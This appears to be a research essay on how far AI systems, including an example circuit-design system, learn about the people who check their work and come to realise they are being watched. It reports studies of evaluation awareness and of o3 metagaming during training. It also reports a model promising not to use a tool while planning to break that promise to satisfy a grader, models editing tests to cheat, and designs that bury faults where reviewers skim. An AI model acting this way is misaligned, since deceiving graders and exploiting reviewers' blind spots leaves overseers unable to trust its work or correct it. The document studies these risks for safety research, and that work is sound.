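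*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to separating words from their use. It compares how similar 18 common English colour terms are inside a language model with how similar the colours look to people. When the model BERT processed the terms in sentences from the web, the average rank correlation across its layers was 0.20. When it processed each term alone, the average was 0.01. This is an imperfect test of what a bare list contains, because BERT had learned from text in both cases and had probably seldom seen a colour term on its own. But simple counts of the words that appear within three words of each colour term also gave a correlation of 0.17. Much of the information therefore seems to lie in how people use the words.

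More recent measurements also show only a weak match. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compared six models' internal representations of colour descriptions with a standard map of perceived colour. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, scores ranged from about 0 to 0.2 and fell towards the final layers. Representations of the same colours in different languages matched each other better, scoring 0.15 to 0.7. A model can still hold usable information about colour when the overall match is weak. At the layers that matched perception best, colours could be classified with 96.7% accuracy.

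A restricted system has no English text to connect with names such as "adder" or "buffer", so it should learn little from them. Developers can avoid even this small risk by giving the blocks arbitrary codes and having a program insert the English names before engineers read the document. They cannot hide how the vocabulary divides circuits into blocks, because the system needs the blocks to write its designs. That division corresponds to the grouping of color chips in the World Color Survey, and that grouping was enough to reveal the border between warm and cool colors.

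### Tasks and revisions

Tasks also reveal a little about the people who set them. Kumar and Garrabrant note in *Thoughts on Human Models* that this is especially true of puzzles adapted to represent more obviously human problems. In the circuit case, a specification for an audio chip that must handle 20 to 20,000 hertz reveals the approximate range of human hearing. Tasks reveal as much to a system with a learned reader model as to one with a fixed vocabulary, so this does not favour either. But a system with a fixed vocabulary can therefore learn more about people than the 341 bits in the choice of blocks.

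Revisions do more to weaken the case for a vocabulary. Suppose the designers track which blocks engineers misread, and each year replace the 4 worst with others from the catalogue. Choosing which 4 to drop and which 4 to add conveys at most about 54 bits, as much as roughly 100 of the engineers' verdicts could. After seven revisions, a system that has trained throughout could have received more information from the changes than from the original choice. This information is also more sensitive, because a block that disappears is probably one that engineers misread.

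A vocabulary revised in this way becomes a slowly updated model of its readers, much like the reward that Wen and colleagues wrote by hand after watching their evaluators.

The developers can limit the leak by training a new system from scratch on the latest vocabulary. The new system receives only one set of 64 blocks, so it gets at most 341 bits, however many revisions came before. More of those bits would now reflect what readers get wrong, but the new system would have no list of the discarded blocks. Retraining does not remove the outer-loop pressure described earlier, because the designers still change the vocabulary until engineers stop objecting.

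### A reading model built from human limits

Developers could also build a reader model from assumptions about what people can see and remember, instead of from records of them reading. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model. One part recognises words, another moves through a sentence, and a third decides which sentences to read or reread. Each part learned by trial and error to balance understanding against effort. The word recogniser, for example, gained 100 points for identifying a word correctly and lost 100 for a mistake and 0.1 for each eye movement. The model could see 8 letters clearly, preview 2 letters of the next word and hold 5 items in short-term memory.

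The model learned these strategies without any records of human reading, yet it behaved much like a human reader. It skipped short, common words and went back to passages where its comprehension was poor. Bai and colleagues also collected data from 32 people reading under time pressure. With 30 seconds per text, participants skipped 39% of words and answered 59% of the questions correctly. With 90 seconds, they skipped 31% and answered 83% correctly. The model's behaviour shifted in the same directions, but it was less accurate about some details and exaggerated the effect of a word's predictability on reading time almost threefold.

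The model still depends on human data in other ways. Bai and colleagues adjusted eight parameters, such as the penalty for going back, to make the simulated reading match human averages. Its limits on sight and memory came from earlier research on people. It also used word frequencies from a body of English text and predictions from GPT-2, a language model trained on human writing.

This puts the model between a fixed vocabulary and a learned reader model. If each of the eight fitted parameters takes 10 bits to write down, they total only 80 bits, fewer than are needed to specify the choice of 64 blocks. But that figure leaves out GPT-2 and everything the researchers built into the model's structure. It is also a poor guide to what a system could learn by consulting the model, which can simulate how a hurried reader would treat any document. A circuit-design system could use the model to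 find the sentences that engineers are likely to skip. If the developers set the model's time limit to forty minutes, its answers would also reflect a procedure fact.

Such a model would still reveal less about the overseers than one trained on their verdicts. It describes an average reader, so it contains none of the habits of these particular engineers. It predicts comprehension rather than approval, so it has no record of the faulty designs that engineers accepted. Developers can inspect its assumptions and change them one at a time. For example, when Bai and colleagues removed the memory limit, the simulated reader understood more than people do and reread less. No one seems to have tested the model on technical documents such as circuit designs, so it is unclear whether it would help make them readable.

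### What a fixed vocabulary costs

A vocabulary limits which designs a system can express briefly. Bédard gives a counting argument that applies to any language. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Useful circuits are much more regular than random strings, but some good ones will still be long in any particular vocabulary. In those cases, a reward for short descriptions pushes the system towards a worse circuit.

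Grünwald accepts a similar drawback for practical reasons. No program can find every object's shortest description in a general-purpose language. A program can do this in a suitably restricted language, but some regular data will then look irregular. Knowledge of the subject can help in choosing a language that misses fewer regularities. Circuit designers have plenty of such knowledge, but it comes mostly from circuits that people designed, and the best design a system finds may look nothing like them.

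The designers could let the system define new blocks for unusual designs. Engineers would then have to learn the new blocks, and a definition could hide a fault. For example, a new block might behave like an adder for every input except one. If the designers kept only the new blocks that engineers accepted, the vocabulary would again record engineers' judgements.

Using only the most basic blocks would reveal very little about the designers, but the results would be unreadable. Aksenov and colleagues measured the length of definitions in MathLib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Definitions there stay about the same length no matter how many layers of other definitions they build on. But when they are written out in primitive terms, their length roughly doubles with each layer, and the longest entry reaches about 10¹⁰⁴ terms. Circuits are far smaller, but the same problem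 arises. An engineer with forty minutes to review a design has 0.06 seconds per gate if it consists of 40,000 separate gates, but 12 seconds per block if it consists of 200 familiar blocks.

A larger vocabulary can make designs shorter, but engineers have to learn more blocks, and the choice of blocks can reveal more. Choosing 128 blocks instead of 64 from the same catalogue raises the limit from 341 bits to about 550.

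Even a well-chosen vocabulary may not match what people find simple. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, modelled a game in which people see a few numbers, such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to the same concept. The model proposed concepts and weighted them partly by how plausible each was before any numbers were shown. With concepts written in English and these initial weights tuned to human ratings, the model closely predicted the average ratings of eight people. It did significantly worse with concepts written in Python code, even with the weights tuned in the same way.

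If the same is true of circuits, descriptions that are short in a formal vocabulary will sometimes be hard for engineers to follow. The developers could reduce this problem by tuning each block's weight to the engineers' judgements, much as Ellis tuned the model to people's ratings. They would then be training a learned reader model that starts from the vocabulary.

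## From facts about readers to awareness of being overseen

A circuit-design system may learn where engineers overlook faults and still have no idea that anyone oversees it. To get there by inference, it would have to draw four conclusions:

1. Its scores come from a stable process.
2. That process is a reader with limits.
3. The reader's verdict has consequences for the system.
4. The system is being judged now.

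The last two are position facts, which the system needs before it can apply what it knows about readers to itself. A reader model helps much more with some of these conclusions than with others.

| Conclusion | From the reader model | From the training loop | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable process | Consistent scores | Many scored attempts | Nothing |
| Reader with limits | The pattern of the reader's mistakes | Practice in exploiting the pattern | The idea of a reader |
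| Consequences | Usually nothing | The consequences, but no description of them | Knowledge of what training is |
| Judged now | Usually nothing | Cues that accompany checking | Knowledge of what the cues mean |

### The four steps in the circuit case

The first conclusion requires no information about people. A simulator that always gives the same circuit the same score is a stable process, and so is a frozen reader model. Engineers are less stable, since they might judge the same document differently on different days. The system can earn high scores through selection alone, without drawing even this conclusion. It becomes useful for the system to represent internally where the score comes from when it has to choose between several drafts before submitting one.

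A reader model contributes most to the second conclusion. In the earlier example, two documents on equally faulty designs had predicted approval rates of 0.12 and 0.68, depending on where they described the fault. Circuit physics cannot explain that gap, so a system that can tell that both designs are faulty has evidence that something besides soundness affects the score. The system wouldn't need many verdicts to detect this effect. Suppose it compares two explanations, one in which the approval rates are 0.12 and 0.68, and another in which both are 0.40. If the first is right, 40 yes-or-no verdicts, split evenly between the two kinds of document, would typically favour it by about 1,000 to 1.

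However, a hurried engineer and a program that skips most appendices could produce the same approval rates, in which case more verdicts would not help the system tell them apart. From the verdicts, the system could infer that the checker has limited capacity. This is close to an idea already present in circuit design, because every circuit has limited memory and speed. To conclude that the checker is a person, the system would need another source, such as engineers' written comments. But to hide a fault, it would only need to know that the checker is limited.

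The third conclusion is harder to reach. Training changes the system's weights between attempts, but the next specification contains no record of the change, and the system that receives it has no earlier version of itself to compare with. The reader model doesn't help much, because it predicts only approval and not what happens afterwards. The system could learn more if the developers let it keep notes between tasks or returned rejected designs to it for revision. Even then, it would mainly learn what rejection means for a design, and would need some knowledge of how developers train and replace systems to understand the consequences for itself.

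For the fourth conclusion, the system needs a sign of whether someone is judging it. The developers could provide one by accident. If they connect the reader model only during training, being able to query it is a sign of training. Invented specifications might also look different from real ones.

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible sign that does not depend on the task. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers turn it off when training ends. Fornasiere and colleagues showed language models two sentences, applied dropout while the model processed one of them, and asked which one it was. When the dropout was strong enough, all eight models were right about 80% of the time or more, and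 most reached 100%. Two models could also, to some extent, name whether the disturbance was dropout or random noise, although their developers had apparently used neither in training.

A circuit-design network might detect dropout equally well, but it would recognise dropout as a sign of training only if it had knowledge of how people build AI. Developers can also remove this sign by training without dropout, as many developers of language models now do.

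If dropout is on during every scored attempt, training never rewards or penalises what the system does when dropout is off. Selection alone therefore cannot directly teach the system to produce good designs with dropout and bad ones without it. That pattern would arise only if the system worked out that no one was scoring it, or if its good behaviour failed by accident when dropout was off.

Selection can do more when the checking varies within training. Suppose about one design in ten is for an aircraft, and the engineers run full simulations of those but only read the documents for the rest. Training then rewards sound designs for aircraft and convincing documents for everything else. The system could learn to be careful only when a thorough check is coming, as if it had drawn the fourth conclusion, without ever drawing the third. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) credits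 Cotra with the related point that even a partial, implicit inference about context can change a system's decisions. A system could therefore acquire some of the dangerous effects of awareness without going through all four steps.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

The closest evidence on the full inference comes from language models that write out their reasoning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied versions of the company's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. They looked for "metagaming", their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, a late version of the model was instructed not to use code. It considered whether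 anyone would find out, reasoned that they could see any code it ran, and decided to comply. In another, it faced an impossible programming task and considered whether hidden tests would catch a workaround.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often the model stated that it was in an alignment test. During this stage, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, although the training included no alignment tasks. It stayed at zero on tests of ability. Broader reasoning about graders and oversight became more common on both kinds of test.

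In one test, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the model was not just reasoning more about everything. The increase also depended on incentives. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya told the model that it was in an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, its reasoning about the evaluation increased over training. It did not increase when a score below the threshold would block deployment. Later versions of the model also searched their environment for a grader more often. These changes did not make the model better behaved, and in many of the alignment tests its rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose.

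The model's ideas about its overseers were unreliable. It used "evaluation" and "training environment" almost interchangeably, and increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it. Across five alignment tests, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but the model used the name for nearly anything related to safety or evaluation. This may have been loose wording rather than a firm false belief.

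Models also reason about graders in real use. Reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's responses, and the model did not show in any of these cases that it knew it was in real use. Mistakes about oversight can be dangerous in both directions. For example, a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is checking may misbehave whenever it wrongly believes that no one is.

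### Whether measures of test awareness agree

The o3 figures depend on what the model wrote, which may differ from what it represented internally. Between the end of this training stage and the model's release, metagaming in one test fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the model had begun to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing about its grader. In another test, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% over the same period.

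Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal and stated test awareness in six open models. They used linear probes, as Nguyen and colleagues had done, to separate test prompts from ordinary user requests. Given one random prompt of each kind, each model's best probe scored the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time. But when the models answered 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, another language model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

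The two measures also picked out different prompts. The rank correlation between them was below 0.19 in every model, and the probe's score carried less than 0.06 bits of information about the rating of stated awareness. In most cases, a random direction in the network did about as well. However, the internal signal can affect what a model writes. Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the test-like side of the probe in four models, and in three of them the average rating of stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

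Researchers cannot settle the matter by asking the models, because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, the question itself suggests a test. Donnelly and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training a model to mark its answers whenever it recognised an evaluation. Without special instructions, the model marked 90.8% of its answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test and 7.7% of its answers to ordinary users. It marked none of its answers to HarmBench, a safety test of harmful requests, but 94.3% of them when the prompt said it was being evaluated. The model apparently recognised the format of an exam much more readily than the purpose of a safety test.

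*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests that evaluation awareness may be several partly related phenomena rather than a single property that a model has or lacks. The results above support this view.

It is less clear how much awareness changes behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which models took more covert actions after researchers removed the models' reasoning about being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues cite a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects on open models' answers.

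### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by changing a model's beliefs and observing what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with versions of o3 from the same stage of training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Under this definition, a system that earns high rewards without representing a grader, as the robotic claw may have done, is not reward-seeking.

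They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, these roles were reversed. The documents described only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership demanded, and never showed a model acting on that information, so that the copies could not imitate an example.

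Giving the leadership the opposite preference solved a problem from earlier trials. When the documents described only one party's wishes, models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that did what the grader wanted might have been trying to please its users or developers.

In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader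 runs unit tests and would fail an honest answer, and it made the promise while planning to break it.

The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Its choices among those three changed much less. If later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents, these choices should have changed as well.

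They also tested whether learning to cheat has the same effect, using two more models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, followed the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the figure rose only from 2 to 15. This difference matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly.

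*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, describes a case without invented documents. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The experiment has important limits. The comparison of early and late versions comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Models did not always recall the implanted beliefs during complex tasks. The documents also made the early version break its promise less often whichever belief it had learned, probably because they drew attention to honesty. This makes the individual percentages harder to interpret, but it does not explain why the two beliefs led to a much larger difference in promise-breaking in the late version.

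There is also evidence from a model whose beliefs no one had altered. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its Claude Fable 5 model represented training environments differently depending on how easily it could exploit them, and that this distinction grew over training. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the model was using that representation.

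### Where the knowledge of graders came from

These results are good evidence that language models use beliefs about graders, but weak evidence about where those beliefs come from. In the experiment on promises, the researchers supplied the beliefs. Their method also assumes that a model already has concepts of a grader, a user and a developer that it can attach new facts to. A circuit-design system would have no such concepts and could not read the documents.

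Language models probably acquire much of this knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. *Exploring Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) Fine-Tuning in LLMs* suggests that they learn to tell tests from real use partly from research papers, articles and code about how people develop AI. Heidari and colleagues could separate test prompts from real-use prompts in models that had only been pretrained. Fornasiere and colleagues cite a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said that its models showed awareness of a grader in most long programming episodes at the start of reinforcement learning.

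Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used 444 prompts from safety tests to track how often an open model said it might be in a test over the course of its training. After pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned this possibility. The rate rose sharply once the developers trained the model to imitate answers written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. On a sample of safety prompts, 21% of those answers mentioned a possible test, so OLMo had evidently picked up some of its talk about tests from them. Training on preferences between answers then reduced the rate, and reinforcement learning raised it again by about half on average.

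That last increase matters most for restricted systems. Reinforcement learning may only amplify ideas a model already has, in which case a system that starts with no ideas about graders would not acquire any. But working out what the grader rewards may be so useful that enough training would produce these ideas from scratch. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think metagaming may be broadly useful for earning high rewards, so intensive training of capable models could favour it whatever the task.

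This usefulness probably depends on how much the graders vary. A model trained on many kinds of task is scored by many graders, and can score higher by working out what each one rewards. If a circuit-design system always faces the same reader model, a fixed habit, such as describing weak modules in an appendix, can score as well as a representation of the reader. If the developers kept replacing the reader model, or used several with different blind spots, the system could gain by identifying which reader it was facing, which would require some representation of readers. The o3 experiments cannot settle this, because they did not compare different kinds of grader on a model that lacked the relevant knowledge.

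Models trained only on old text could provide part of the answer. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters whose training text all dates from before 1930. Talkie should know a lot about examiners, inspectors and tired clerks but nothing about how people train AI. Researchers could train Talkie against a reader model and check whether Talkie starts to represent a judge whose verdicts change it. If it did, that would show that a system can reach the third conclusion without knowing about AI development. No one seems to have tried this. The researchers would have to avoid example answers written by modern language models, because these could teach Talkie about AI development. The experiment also could not show whether a system can reach the second conclusion without knowledge of people, because Talkie has read so much about them.

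### A highly capable system with goals

Leaving out the reader model may not keep a very capable system ignorant of people. In the 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah mostly accepted the case for restricting systems somewhat smarter than humans. A system that plans to behave well until it can safely betray its overseers has to understand them, so one that knows little about people is unlikely to succeed. But Shah was far more worried about restricted systems that are much more capable than this. If such a system has goals, it will probably seek more resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people. It could learn about them quickly and then act against them.

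Garrabrant agreed that restriction was not a permanent solution and saw it as a way to get useful work from AI before facing the harder problem. An audience member added that a system might not need to know that its overseers are human, because if it understood agents in general, it could try to attack whoever was running its sandbox. Garrabrant found general reasoning about agents worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and was unsure whether a very powerful system could do without it. Shah thought anyone trying to exclude dangerous kinds of reasoning should probably exclude general reasoning about agents too.

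Shah's argument depends on the system having goals that extend beyond its current task. Training on one circuit at a time does not obviously produce such goals, although it does not rule them out. The argument also depends on what the system can observe. The data-processing inequality still applies to the system, but it might learn far more from human-designed circuits and specifications than its developers expect.

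Shah's argument therefore weakens the case for restriction, but a reader model could still do harm. A capable system without one would have to discover that it has readers and then find out what they overlook. With a reader model trained on the engineers' own verdicts, it could learn what they overlook from a few queries.

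## Whether reader information can be withheld, isolated or measured

Developers who want a restricted system to know little about its readers can try to keep that information out of the system or confine it to a separate component. In both cases, they need a way to measure whether they succeeded.

### Hiding information about people

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, considered whether hiding information about humans could stop a question-answering system from learning to predict what a person would say instead of answering honestly. If developers reward the answers that people judge correct, both strategies earn the same reward wherever people are right, and Christiano worried that prediction might be easier to learn. In the circuit case, suppose a buffer overflows on a rare input and the engineers would miss this. If asked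 whether the buffer can overflow, an honest system would answer yes and a predicting system would answer no.

Christiano described two ways a system might come to predict people. It might already have a model of humans and reuse it to answer questions. Withholding all information about humans would prevent this. Alternatively, the system might learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human picture and report what humans would believe. Withholding other information about humans can't prevent this, because the training answers contain enough information to work out how humans see the world. For example, several thousand answers from engineers about buffers would show which overflows they notice.

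Information about people also probably can't be hidden completely. Christiano expected artefacts such as human-designed circuits to reveal some information about how people reason and which concepts come naturally to them. The system might then mix the two strategies, answering mostly from its knowledge of circuits but also using whatever it had learned about people.

Christiano's more general objection was that safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from a system that keeps improving. He preferred methods that work even if the system has a good model of humans and of its own training. He made a partial exception for a training process too complex for the system to predict, perhaps because other AI systems take part in it. Developers could increase that complexity as the system improved, which they can't do with a fixed set of hidden facts.

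Christiano allowed that moderate leakage might be fine, but was uncomfortable relying on this. A hypothetical example shows how leakage could be harmless. Engineers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about circuits and get 50 wrong, and an AI system is rewarded for agreeing with them. A system that understands the circuits perfectly and answers honestly agrees with them 950 times. With vague information about the engineers, it might suspect mistakes on 60 questions and be right about 20 of them. Giving the false answer to all 60 would gain it 20 agreements and lose it 40, so honesty would earn more reward.

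Whether a leak is tolerable depends mostly on which facts leak, because false answers benefit the system only where it can tell that the engineers are more likely wrong than right. Knowing about one strong blind spot is enough. In the earlier example, engineers approved 68% of faulty designs whose documents described the fault in an appendix, so a system that called those designs sound would match the engineers' verdict about two times in three.

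Some evidence suggests that a larger model does not automatically recover what its developers left out of its training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed the medical parts of training documents instead of discarding whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and in the largest it made learning medicine take 7,000 times as much computing power. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether its filtered models lacked knowledge of biology or only practice with the exam format. After training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, a filtered model still did significantly worse than the unfiltered one on questions about hazardous biology. Neither study tested knowledge about readers, which is harder to withhold because every verdict on the system's work supplies some of it.

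### Telling kinds of thought apart

In the February 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant doubted that overseers could see inside a system clearly enough to let it model people and step in when it began to manipulate them. Garrabrant guessed that twenty years of serious effort might let people distinguish a very capable system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers for legitimate purposes from one that is trying to manipulate them. By then Garrabrant considered this the strongest reason to keep human models out, and noted that it was missing from *Thoughts on Human Models*.

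The concern is that overseers would struggle to notice if a system that models people started manipulating them, and it doesn't depend on manipulation being likely. An internal state that tracks how engineers read is a warning sign if the circuit-design system has no reader model, but developers should expect such states if it has one. The system could use the fact that engineers skim appendices to move a warning to page 1, or to move the mention of a fault into an appendix. Overseers could not tell which just by finding that the system represents this fact.

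Shah was more optimistic about oversight but agreed that the second distinction is harder than the first. The first may not be easy either, because a circuit-design system might represent its reader only as a checker with limited capacity. Overseers who searched for thoughts about people might then find only what looked like thoughts about hardware.

### A solver and a translator

Developers could instead give the technical work to one component and the knowledge of readers to another. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built a system divided in a similar way, but their aim was to reduce the accuracy lost when a model is trained to make its answers checkable. In Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier experiments, the prover trained to write readable solutions solved about 60% of the maths problems, compared with about 80% for a prover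 trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee attribute this loss to training one model both to find the answer and to make it checkable.

They first trained a solver, rewarding it only for correct final answers, and then froze it. A second model, the translator, received each problem with the solver's solution and rewrote the solution. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince a smaller verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the true answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and the translator and verifier trained in turn for eight rounds.

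Kim and Lee prove that in the ideal outcome of this game, the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, and the verifier accepts every correct translation and no wrong solution. Training only approximates this ideal. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Kim and Lee's version of the ordinary game, which has a single prover, reached 22.3%. They caution that part of this gap may be because the single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

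The solver's reward contained no information about the verifier, so only the translator could learn from this training how to convince a checker. However, both models started as the same chat model, which already knew a great deal about people, so separating the training signals did not keep that knowledge from the solver.

In a circuit version, the developers would train the solver on circuit data and simulations, then freeze it. A translator trained against the reader model would write the documents. The solver would have no way to place faults where engineers look least. The separation would protect the design more than the document, though, because the translator could still describe an existing fault in an appendix, where engineers are more likely to miss it.

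Kim and Lee's faithfulness test would also be too weak for circuits, because it only compares final answers. A document could state a circuit's output correctly but misdescribe how the circuit works, so a program would have to compare the description with the circuit itself. Wrong solutions are another problem, because the faithful translator in the formal game gets a higher reward for making the solver's wrong answers convincing. In training, Kim and Lee changed the reward so that when the solver was wrong, scores further above average counted against the translator. Developers can do this only where they know the right answer.

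Several kinds of feedback would undo the separation:

- The developers retrain the solver on the engineers' verdicts.
- They train it on documents that the translator wrote.
- They let the translator ask for a different design when it can't explain the first one.

A maths translator can replace a tangled argument with a simpler one, provided the answer stays the same. In circuit design, the circuit is itself the product, so the translator can't replace it, and a tangled circuit may have no readable explanation. Developers would therefore be tempted to reward the solver for designs that translate well, and that reward would carry information about readers.

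Nobody has yet shown that this separation helps people check solutions. Kim and Lee ran no human experiments, though they observed that the translations became shorter and more structured. In one published example, the problem is to find how many library books were borrowed over two days. The final translation calculates 42 for the first day and 126 for the second, then gives the total as 168 without showing the addition. A person might find this harder to check than the wordier version it replaced.

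### Why the information is hard to measure

Garrabrant suggested looking for something like mutual information between a system and humans, but did not think mutual information itself was the right measure. The right concept, perhaps a "logical" version of mutual information, might not exist yet.

A comment on Christiano's analysis raises a more basic problem: mutual information measures a reduction in uncertainty, but "what humans are like" has only one value, so there is no uncertainty to reduce. The mutual information is then zero, however much the system has learned. To get a meaningful figure, researchers would have to repeat the whole training process in many worlds with different humans. The upper bound calculated earlier treats the engineers as if they were drawn at random from many possible engineers, which sets a limit on the information but doesn't give researchers a way to measure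 it.

The commenter considered training a second model, an adversary, to answer questions about people from the restricted system's internal states. But the adversary might learn the facts during its own training, so its success would be weak evidence that the restricted system contained them. If researchers limited the adversary's training or computing power to prevent this, the restricted system might hold the information in a form the adversary couldn't decode.

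Researchers can plant a signal in training data and vary it, though they can't vary humanity itself. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) did this in *Behavioral Canaries* to test whether outsiders could detect that a company had trained a model on private documents. They planted a preference in the feedback data, so that when a document contained a rare marker, answers with an unusual pattern, such as a string of emojis, earned approval more often. For each of two datasets, they trained 100 language models, half with access to the documents. With the preference planted in 1% of the data, their test on one dataset identified 67% of the models that had seen the documents and wrongly flagged 10% of the others.

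Because Chen and colleagues assigned the training at random, mutual information has a definite value here. A yes-or-no test with those error rates provides about 0.27 of the 1 bit needed to identify which training a model received. Only about 17% to 23% of the preference's strength in the reward model carried over to the final models, and the signal collapsed when the planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the data.

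### A proposed test with simulated readers

The same approach could measure what a restricted system learns about its readers. No one seems to have run such a test, and the numbers below are only illustrative.

1. Researchers write eight programs that act as readers of eight-section documents. Each program catches 90% of the faults described in seven of the sections and 20% of those in the remaining one, which is different for each reader.
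2. They train 80 copies of a restricted system from the same starting weights and on the same circuit data, assigning ten copies at random to each reader. A reader model trained on that reader's verdicts connects to the system by one of the four routes described earlier. The tasks are hard enough that every system produces some faulty designs.
3. An investigator who doesn't know the assignments examines each system's documents or internal states and names the neglected section.

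An investigator who guessed would be right for about 10 of the 80 systems. If the investigator were right for 60, Fano's inequality implies that the evidence carries at least 1.5 of the 3 bits needed to identify a reader. The investigator could not have known the answers beforehand, so the commenter's problem with the adversary does not arise.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model on scores from a simulated judge and added a bonus when an answer contained a planted feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They tested four features on two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. An AI agent then tried to identify when the exploitation began from training logs that included the total scores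 but not the separate bonus. Across the six runs, the estimates from the best version of the agent fell outside the researchers' own range of plausible starting points by a total of only 11 training steps. An investigator can therefore recover at least some planted weaknesses from outputs and scores. Wang and colleagues did not examine whether the model represented the judge internally.

In their results, models also found a bias sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers, so the planted blind spots should differ in how strongly they correlate with good work. *BA-DPO* (2026) splits each annotator's bias into a shared average and a personal deviation. It proves that a model trained on the annotators' preferences can absorb the average but can't represent the deviations if it never observes who is judging. Researchers should therefore either train each system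 against a single blind spot or tell it which reader it faces.

The investigator could compare each system's internal states before and after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that, in language models, the average change in activations on the first few words of unrelated text revealed what the extra training had been about. An AI investigator with this information was over 30 times better at identifying specific details of that training than one that could only question the model.

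Changes in output probabilities can also reveal what a model has learned. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined a model that had acquired 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and was then trained to conceal them. The researchers listed the words that the training had made more likely in ordinary text, and these pointed to at least a third of the beliefs. The word "chocolate", for example, pointed to a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. For a circuit-design system, which produces no such words, an investigator could look for changes in how likely it is to put each kind of module in each section.

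### What the outcomes would show

| Outcome | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The investigator can name the blind spot from the documents | Reader information reached the system and changed its work |
| A system's faulty designs pass its own reader more often than the other seven | The change also makes checking less reliable |
| The investigator can name the blind spot only from internal states | The system stores the information without visibly using it on these tasks |
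| The investigator does no better than chance | Little, unless the same methods find a blind spot that researchers put there directly |

The second outcome is the most important for safety. Researchers would test for it by having all eight readers judge every system's designs. If a system had only learned to write clearer documents, its own reader should not judge its faulty designs much more favorably than the other readers do.

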